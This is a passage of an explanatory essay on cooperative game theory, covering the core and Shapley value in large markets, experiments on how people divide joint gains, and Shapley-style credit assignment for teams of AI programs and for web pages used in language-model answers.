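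Neyman reports a related theorem, also due to Hart, that if the values of finite approximations to a continuum market have a common limit, this limit is the centre of symmetry of the core. For gloves, the core is a line segment and its centre is the midpoint. If a bicycle needs a frame, a pair of wheels and a chain, and all three are equally plentiful, the core contains every way of dividing the benefit among the three groups of owners. These divisions form a triangle, which has no centre of symmetry, so there is no common limit.

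The limit depends on how much each agent owns. As agents arrive in random order, the gain goes to the owners of whichever part is scarcest at the time. If all owners hold equal amounts, each part is scarcest a third of the time. But if each frame owner holds a much larger stock than the other owners do, the supply of frames fluctuates far more. Frames are then scarcest about half the time, and their owners get half the benefit instead of a third. With only two parts, each is scarcer half the time whatever the size of the holdings, so the problem doesn't arise for gloves.

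Hart's *Measure-Based Values of Market Games* remedies this by requiring consistency with a given population. If we know that the three groups of owners are the same size and their members have equal holdings, each group gets a third. The result then depends on the sizes of the groups, which the core and the market don't use.

### Increasing returns

The cube pool remains a problem for a different reason. Suppose very many agents together put in the 6 units. The value gives them 36 per unit, but half the agents, chosen at random, can produce only 27, an eighth of the total of 216. A random sample therefore no longer produces in proportion to its size, and agents add much more when they arrive late.

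Because the pool is convex, giving each agent what it adds in any single order of arrival produces a core division. The agents who supply the first 3 units then get 27, and those who supply the last 3 get 189. Any half of the units can arrive first or last, so a core division can give any half as little as 27 or as much as 189. Dividing the units among more agents doesn't narrow this range.

No competitive answer exists. One more unit would add value at a rate of 108, and paying that rate for all 6 units would cost 648. When projects are worth doing because of their size, the number of participants does little to settle how they should share the gains.

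### Places that nobody can buy

Many assignment problems involve no money, as when a city assigns children to schools. The city can instead give each child an equal budget of tokens to buy chances of a place. In models with a continuum of children, the efficient, envy-free assignments are exactly those that such markets produce. Miralles and Pycia (2017), in *Large vs. Continuum Assignment Economies*, show that finite populations don't approach this result as they grow, even if budgets may differ by amounts that shrink to zero.

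They attribute the failure to satiation. A child who is certain to get its favourite school has no use for more tokens, whereas the arguments about rice and beans assume that an agent can always benefit from a slightly larger budget. Miralles and Pycia prove in *Foundations of Pseudomarkets* that suitable budgets and prices can still support efficient assignments without money, but the budgets may have to be unequal. Anyone who uses a continuum model to justify equal budgets should therefore check whether the conclusion holds for a large but finite number of children.

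### Staying small

The agreement between the rules can also give small agents a reason to merge, and the rules may then disagree. In the market with 100 right gloves and 200 left ones, the Shapley value gives all the left-glove owners together less than 2 of the 100 units of benefit. If they form a cartel that acts as one agent, it gives them 50. The core gives them nothing before the merger and allows them anything from 0 to 100 afterwards.

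Rosenmüller and Sudhölter study large markets of this kind and use another solution, the modified nucleolus, to explain why the abundant side would form a cartel. In their account, the cartel profits because it can prevent trade. If all the workers in the farming example likewise bargain as one agent against very many landowners, their share of the harvest under the Shapley value rises from 50 to 66.7. The equivalence theorems therefore apply only if something stops the agents from combining, such as the cost of organising or a law against cartels.

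### Who owned the land

With many landowners and many workers, the core, the value and the market all give half the harvest to the landowners. If one person in a hundred owns land and the other 99 supply labour, each landowner gets 99 times as much as a worker. If people care only about how much of the harvest they receive, the no-envy rule requires equal shares, and the other rules agree with it only if everyone's starting land and labour have the same total market value.

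Agreement is even easier if the starting allocation is already efficient. Angelopoulos (2024), in *‘Pareto, Edgeworth, Walras, Shapley’ Equivalence in a Small Economy*, shows that several solutions then coincide even in a small population whose members have convex preferences. Trade can't make anyone better off without hurting somebody else, so agents can keep what they have, even if one of them started with nearly everything.

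## How people and AI systems divide joint gains

The theorems show which properties a rule can combine, but not which of them people care about when dividing money. Experimenters can compare the rules with what people choose, because three agents and a few known worths are enough to tell most of the rules apart.

In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, De Clippel and Rozen (2020) asked people at Brown University to divide money among three others. In one version, the three are musicians who can play as a trio or in pairs but not alone. The trio will collect $900, and the pairs could have collected $800, $600 and $400. Equal division gives each musician $300. The Shapley value gives them $400, $300 and $200, and the only division in the core gives them $500, $300 and $100. On average, people chose $374, $296 and $231.

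The musicians were hypothetical, but two other versions used real money. In one, three participants answered quiz questions to earn objects, such as a left shoe or a bicycle frame, that were worth money in the right combinations. In the other, participants got the same objects at random. The people dividing the money saw only what each combination of participants was worth. They earned a dollar per decision whatever they chose, and one randomly selected decision determined what the three participants got.

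Each person divided the money in seven games. De Clippel and Rozen excluded 12 of the 286 people for dividing it unequally among three identical recipients. The table shows the other 274 people's average choices in three of the games, with the musicians' amounts divided by ten.

| Worths in dollars | Quiz version | Musicians | Shapley value | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {1, 3} make 40, {2, 3} nothing, all three 40 | 17.7, 11.4, 10.9 | 21.7, 8.9, 9.4 | 26.7, 6.7, 6.7 | 40, 0, 0 |
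| {1, 2} make 80, {1, 3} 60, {2, 3} 40, all three 90 | 34.0, 29.0, 26.9 | 37.4, 29.6, 23.1 | 40, 30, 20 | 50, 30, 10 |
| {1, 2} make 60, other pairs nothing, all three 60 | 24.3, 24.4, 11.3 | 24.8, 25.6, 9.5 | 30, 30, 0 | Nothing for agent 3 |

The top row shows the glove market, where agent 1 owns the scarce glove. The core gives this agent everything, but people gave it about half. In the bottom row, agent 3 adds nothing to any group but still gets at least about a sixth of the money.

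### A mixture of two rules

A mixture of equal division and the Shapley value describes the average shares well, accounting for more than 97% of the variation in how far they depart from equality in each version. The best-fitting weight on the Shapley value is 37% in both versions with real money and 61% for the musicians.

The mixture also has a basis in the axioms. Average choices treated interchangeable recipients alike and were close to additive. For example, one game is the same as the top row of the table, except that all three recipients together make $30 more. Under additivity, each should get $10 more, and in the quiz version they got between $9.84 and $10.15 more. Across all versions, three of 18 tests rejected additivity. The data clearly contradict only the null player axiom, which gives nothing to an agent who adds nothing.

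If nobody can make anything alone, the remaining axioms leave open only how much of a pair's gain should go to the agent outside the pair. Additivity lets us divide each pair's gain separately, and symmetry gives the pair's two members equal shares. The outsider gets nothing under the Shapley value and a third under equal division. If we mix the two rules, the outsider gets 21% with a 37% weight on the Shapley value and 13% with a 61% weight.

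The weight was the same whether the recipients had earned their objects or received them by chance. This doesn't show that people ignore effort when they can see it, because the people dividing the money didn't know how hard the quiz was or how anyone had performed. De Clippel and Rozen point out that many may have treated the quiz results as if they were random.

The core describes these choices poorly. In four of the games, the core contains a single division, and the Shapley value lies halfway between that division and equal shares. The fitted weights therefore place people's choices only 18% of the way from equality to the core in the versions with real money, and 31% of the way for the musicians. But the recipients couldn't leave, so the people dividing the money didn't have to worry about losing them. The experiment is evidence about what people think is fair, and the core could still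 predict what the musicians would do if they negotiated for themselves.

People also differed in ways the averages don't show. Many individual choices lie on or near the line between equal shares and the Shapley value, but at different points along it. Some people divided equally whenever the total was divisible by three. In the quiz version, the mixture of equal shares and the Shapley value fitted 93% of people better than either the nucleolus or another egalitarian rule. The mixture had an advantage in this comparison because its weight is adjustable.

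### What each person could make alone

In all seven games, a person alone could make nothing. D'Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, removed this restriction and got a very different result. They asked online workers in the United States to divide 60 pieces of gold among three fictional players of a video game, Alice, Bob and Charlie. After they excluded people who answered too quickly or gave nonsensical answers, 75 participants remained in one experiment and 74 in another.

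The first experiment compared games with the same Shapley value but different sources of inequality. In one game, the players could make 40, 10 and 10 alone, and any pair could make 60. In another, nobody could make anything alone, and the pairs could make 45, 45 and 15. The Shapley value is 30, 15 and 15 in both. People chose much more unequal shares when the players differed in what they could make alone. In every game, at least a third of the participants chose equal shares.

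The other experiment tested whether knowing what each person can make alone could mislead people. In one game, Alice can make 10 alone, while Bob and Charlie can make nothing. Alice and Bob together make 40, Bob and Charlie make 20, and Alice and Charlie make only 10. The Shapley value gives Alice and Bob 25 each and Charlie 10. Most participants instead treated Bob and Charlie roughly alike and gave Alice more, although Bob contributes far more to pairs than Charlie does. In four games of another kind, nobody chose the Shapley value.

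D'Eon and Larson conclude that mixtures of equal division and the Shapley value are not a good model of people's choices. A simpler rule, which gives each player what it could make alone plus an equal part of the surplus, matches the direction of people's answers in the game with Alice and Bob. It yields 26.7, 16.7 and 16.7, so Bob and Charlie receive the same amount. The same rule is one of the two ways to split the earnings of Teresa and David, the pianist and violinist, if their old salaries count. But division in proportion to solo worths also gives Bob and Charlie equal amounts, so we can't tell from the direction of the answers which rule people had in mind.

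People may emphasize solo worths because they believe that what someone can do alone shows what that person deserves, or because marginal contributions to pairs take more effort to calculate. If the second explanation is right, some people might change their answers after seeing the calculation. The results therefore don't show whether a rule that ignores pairs would seem fair to people who understood its consequences.

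Self-interest gives people with a stake in the outcome another reason to depart from the Shapley value. De Clippel and Rozen describe an experiment by John Nash and three colleagues in which groups of three played 40 rounds of bargaining. In each round, one player gained the right to divide the money, and that player always either took the largest share or divided it equally. But self-interest may change people's behaviour more than their idea of fairness. In *Fair Division in Unanimity Bargaining with Subjective Claims*, Gantner, Horn and Kerschbamer (2013) asked both the people who would receive the money and impartial spectators what would be fair. After the researchers corrected for the recipients' bias towards themselves, both groups' answers pointed to the same division.

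### Shapley credit for teams of programs

Researchers who train AI systems to work in teams use similar rules to help each system learn, rather than to divide a benefit fairly. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs try out actions and adjust them to get more reward. If the team receives a single reward, it is hard to tell whether a particular program's action helped. A credit scheme solves this by giving each program a separate signal. To calculate a Shapley value, researchers can define a group's worth as what the team would earn if every program outside the group took some default action. A simulator can measure this directly.

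Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*, divide half the team's reward equally and the other half by estimated Shapley value. This is the mixture that de Clippel and Rozen fitted to people's choices, with a weight of 50%. Ding and colleagues compare it to a base salary with a performance bonus. They include the equal half because estimates of contribution are often wrong, and a program whose contribution is underestimated for a long time may get too little reward to learn from.

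The researchers' algorithm estimates the Shapley values by sampling groups of programs at random and using records of past actions to predict what a program adds to each group. The researchers tested it on three sets of simulated tasks, including one with pairs of robotic hands, and report better results than existing methods, especially on tasks where the programs depend heavily on one another.

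Ding and colleagues also claim that their mixture is in the core of every convex game, which can't be right as stated. Suppose agent 1 makes 10 alone and agent 2 adds nothing. The game is convex, but the mixture gives agent 1 only 7.5. If the agents were firms, agent 1 would leave. A program in training can't leave, so the error does little harm to the algorithm, but it would matter to anyone who used the same formula to pay independent partners.

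Unlike payments, training signals don't have to add up to the amount available. Garrido-Merchán shows that last-in contributions can therefore be good signals, even though they often add up to more than that amount. A program's last-in contribution is the team's reward minus what the team would have earned if the program had taken its default action. The amount subtracted doesn't depend on what the program did, so the action that is best for the team also gives the program the most credit.

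The Shapley value lacks this property, even though its shares always sum to the total. Suppose program 2 makes nothing alone, and program 1 can choose between two actions.

| Program 1's action | Makes alone | Makes with program 2 | Last-in credit | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 8 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Cooperative | 0 | 12 | 12 | 6 |

The cooperative action is better for the team, but Shapley credit would teach program 1 to act independently, because half of this credit depends on what the program could do alone. Ding and colleagues' formula doesn't correct this, since it gives credits of 7 and 6. The higher Shapley value for the independent action makes sense as a payment, since a partner who could make 8 alone would demand more than one who could make nothing, but it is a mistake to use it to teach a program that always works in the team.

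The designer of a team of programs with one owner therefore wants signals that lead to good behaviour and doesn't need to ask whether a program would accept its share.

### Paying the sources of an answer

The problem of sharing credit among independent parties already arises for AI systems that answer questions by reading web pages. Harris, Prasad and Trockman (2026), in *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core*, propose a way to divide the value of an answer among the creators of the material in the model's context window, which is the text the model reads when it answers. They define the worth of a group of creators as the value the answer would have had if the model had used only their material.

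Suppose page A contains the whole answer to a question, while pages B and C each contain a different half of it. If a correct answer is worth 1, then A is worth 1 alone, and B and C are worth 1 together. The core is empty because any division in it would have to give at least 1 to A and at least 1 to B and C together, but there is only 1 to divide.

| Rule | A | B | C | Shortfall of A | Shortfall of B and C |
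|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Least core, most equal version | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Harris and colleagues choose the least core, which makes the largest shortfall of any group as small as possible. They prefer it to the Shapley value because the Shapley value can leave some group with a strong incentive to withdraw, as it does with B and C here. If several divisions tie, they use the one with the smallest sum of squared shares, which is the most equal.

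It isn't clear that B and C could get 1 by withdrawing. Their pages are worth what the platform's model could earn from them, and B and C can't take the model or its users when they leave. Their threat is credible if a rival platform would pay for the same pages. Otherwise the shortfall is at most a measure of unfairness.

Computing the least core directly would require a separate condition for every group of pages, which is over four billion conditions for 32 pages. Harris and colleagues avoid this with a method called constraint generation:

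1. Start with a small list of groups, and find the division that makes the largest shortfall on the list as small as possible.
2. Search for a group outside the list that has a larger shortfall.
3. If the search finds one, add it to the list and recalculate. Otherwise, stop.

In the example, a list containing only A gives everything to A, with no shortfall. The search then finds that B and C are short by 1. Adding them to the list changes the division to half for A and a quarter each for B and C.

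The search can check groups at random or use a language model to pick out groups that may receive too little. If random search checks about 920 groups per round for at most 100 rounds, one can be 99% sure that no more than 1% of groups fall short by more than the smallest achievable amount. Using the language model is faster but has no such guarantee.

### How well a language model divides

Harris and colleagues tested these methods on 32 questions from an existing benchmark and 32 from a set they created, with up to 32 pages per question. Gemini 3 Flash answered each question from a chosen group of pages, and a second call to the model checked the answer. For each division, they measured a shortfall that 99% of randomly sampled groups did not exceed.

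On the benchmark, constraint generation with random search reached a shortfall of about 0.64 with a median of 2,200 calls to the model. An earlier method that samples groups once, without updating the list, needed 8,192 calls for the same result. When the language model guided the search, the method typically needed 64 to 145 calls, but the shortfall was often higher. Some of the shortfall can be unavoidable, because no method can get below 0.5 when two separate groups of pages can each answer the question.

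They also asked the language model to give a least-core division in a single call, without telling it which groups could answer the question. On average, its shortfall was within about 20% of the earlier method's on the benchmark and 10% on the new questions, but results varied widely between questions. On some, the model matched the earlier method with a shortfall of 0.50, while on another it left a shortfall of 0.90 when 0.67 was possible.

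These results show how well a model can apply a rule that someone else has chosen, but not which division it would choose as fair, so we can't compare them directly with people's choices in the experiments on musicians and quizzes. They also come from a single model from December 2025. Harris and colleagues expect other models to perform similarly but didn't test any.

Different methods can produce divisions with similar shortfalls but give credit to very different pages. The earlier sampling method gave some credit to 72% of the irrelevant pages, and gave none to only 3.6% of the pages labelled as containing the full answer. When the language model guided the search, at most 2% of the irrelevant pages got credit, but up to 47% of the pages with the full answer got none. A creator would care about which pages get credit at least as much as about the largest shortfall. Choosing the most equal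 division left fewer pages with the full answer without credit, but gave credit to more irrelevant pages.

### Rewards that can be copied

Two libraries that pool their manuscripts to train a program that reads old handwriting can each have a copy of it, whereas they would have to split the revenue from a product. *A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources* (Filter, Möller and Özçep, 2025) studies rewards that can be copied in this way. Each participant gets access to a dataset or trained model, possibly a limited version, and the rewards don't have to add up to a fixed total.

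Filter and colleagues require at least one member of each group to get the full value that the group produces. No member can get more than this, or less than they could make alone. The main fairness condition, balanced reciprocity, requires any two members to gain equally from each other's participation. This is the balanced contributions property that leads to the Shapley value when the shares must add up to the total. The result is different here because only the highest reward must equal the group's value. Filter and colleagues prove that exactly one list of rewards satisfies both conditions if agents outside a group get what they could make alone.

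In one of their examples, three agents have data worth 1, 2 and 3, with no overlap, so any group's data is worth the sum. To calculate the rewards, we start with pairs. Agents 1 and 2 together have data worth 3. If agent 2 gets all of this data, it gains 1 over what it had alone, so agent 1 must also gain 1 and gets 2. In the same way, agents 1 and 3 get 2 and 4 as a pair, and agents 2 and 3 get 4 and 5.

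When all three agents cooperate, agent 3 gets the full 6. It would get 5 without agent 1, so it gains 1 from agent 1. Agent 1 must also gain 1 from agent 3. It would get 2 without agent 3, so it gets 3. Agent 3 gains 2 from agent 2, so agent 2 must also gain 2 from agent 3. Agent 2 would get 3 without agent 3, so it gets 5.

| Rule | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1 | 2 | 3 |
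| Scaled Shapley value | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Balanced reciprocity | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Full access for everyone | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The ordinary Shapley value satisfies balanced reciprocity, but it gives the agents no more than they had alone, even though they could share without losing anything. An earlier proposal scales it up so that the largest contributor gets everything, but the scaled value no longer satisfies balanced reciprocity. With only agents 1 and 2, for example, it gives them 1.5 and 3, so agent 1 gains 0.5 and agent 2 gains 1. The proposal also allows an exponent that reduces the gaps between agents. It can be chosen so that agents 1 and 2 gain equally, but then agents 1 and 3 gain unequally when only those two share.

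Full access for everyone would be better for agents 1 and 2 and no worse for agent 3, so balanced reciprocity is inefficient. Filter and colleagues accept this because full access would not reward larger contributions. An agent with little data could add almost nothing and still get as much as everyone else. This is a good reason to limit access while the agents are still deciding what to contribute. Once the data is in the pool, the limits only reduce what agents 1 and 2 can do with it.

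Balanced reciprocity can also make two agents lose equally from each other's presence. In an example with four agents, the group is worth 9, and removing either agent 1 or agent 2 doesn't change that. Each of the two gets 7 if the other is absent but 5 if both take part. Neither uses up anything the other needs, yet each would want to keep the other out. The rule gives each less because the other can replace it, as the core does with the owners of left gloves.

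### Uncertain worths and duplicate agents

Cooperative game theory usually assumes that the worth of every group is known. This is often reasonable for programs in a simulator, because the designer can run the team with some members replaced. It is much less reasonable for web pages, because the platform observes only the answer based on all the pages and has to estimate what other groups would have produced. In the benchmark that Harris and colleagues used, Gemini 3 Flash answered correctly from only 64% of the single pages that were supposed to contain the answer. Some pages were mislabeled, and the prompts may also have been at fault. The opposite error occurs when the model ignores its instructions and answers from what it already knows, which makes useless pages seem valuable.

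A few errors of this kind can have large effects. Suppose a question has 32 pages, and a correct answer requires all of the first 16. If the estimate wrongly treats the other 16 as also enough for a correct answer, it is wrong about only one group of pages in 65,000, but the least core will give half the credit to pages that contributed nothing. Harris and colleagues prove that the effect depends on how errors are distributed among groups, so a low overall error rate isn't enough.

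A platform that collects the revenue can carry out any division it chooses, and a team's designer controls every training signal. A division is harder to enforce when the rewards are copies that agents could share. For example, balanced reciprocity gives agent 1 access worth 3 and agent 3 access worth 6, which works only if agent 3 can't pass its copy to agent 1.

The number of agents may not be fixed either. In the benchmark, some pages with full answers appeared twice, word for word. If page A in the earlier example has an exact copy, there are three separate ways to answer the question: from A, from its copy, or from B and C. The least core gives each a third, so someone who owns both copies gets 2/3 instead of 1/2. Copying also raises the owner's share under the Shapley value, from 2/3 to 5/6. With k copies of A, the least core gives their owner k/(k + 1), the same share an agent can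 get by dividing its half of a password among k false names. A platform can look for exact duplicates, but a language model can rewrite a page so that the copy looks new.
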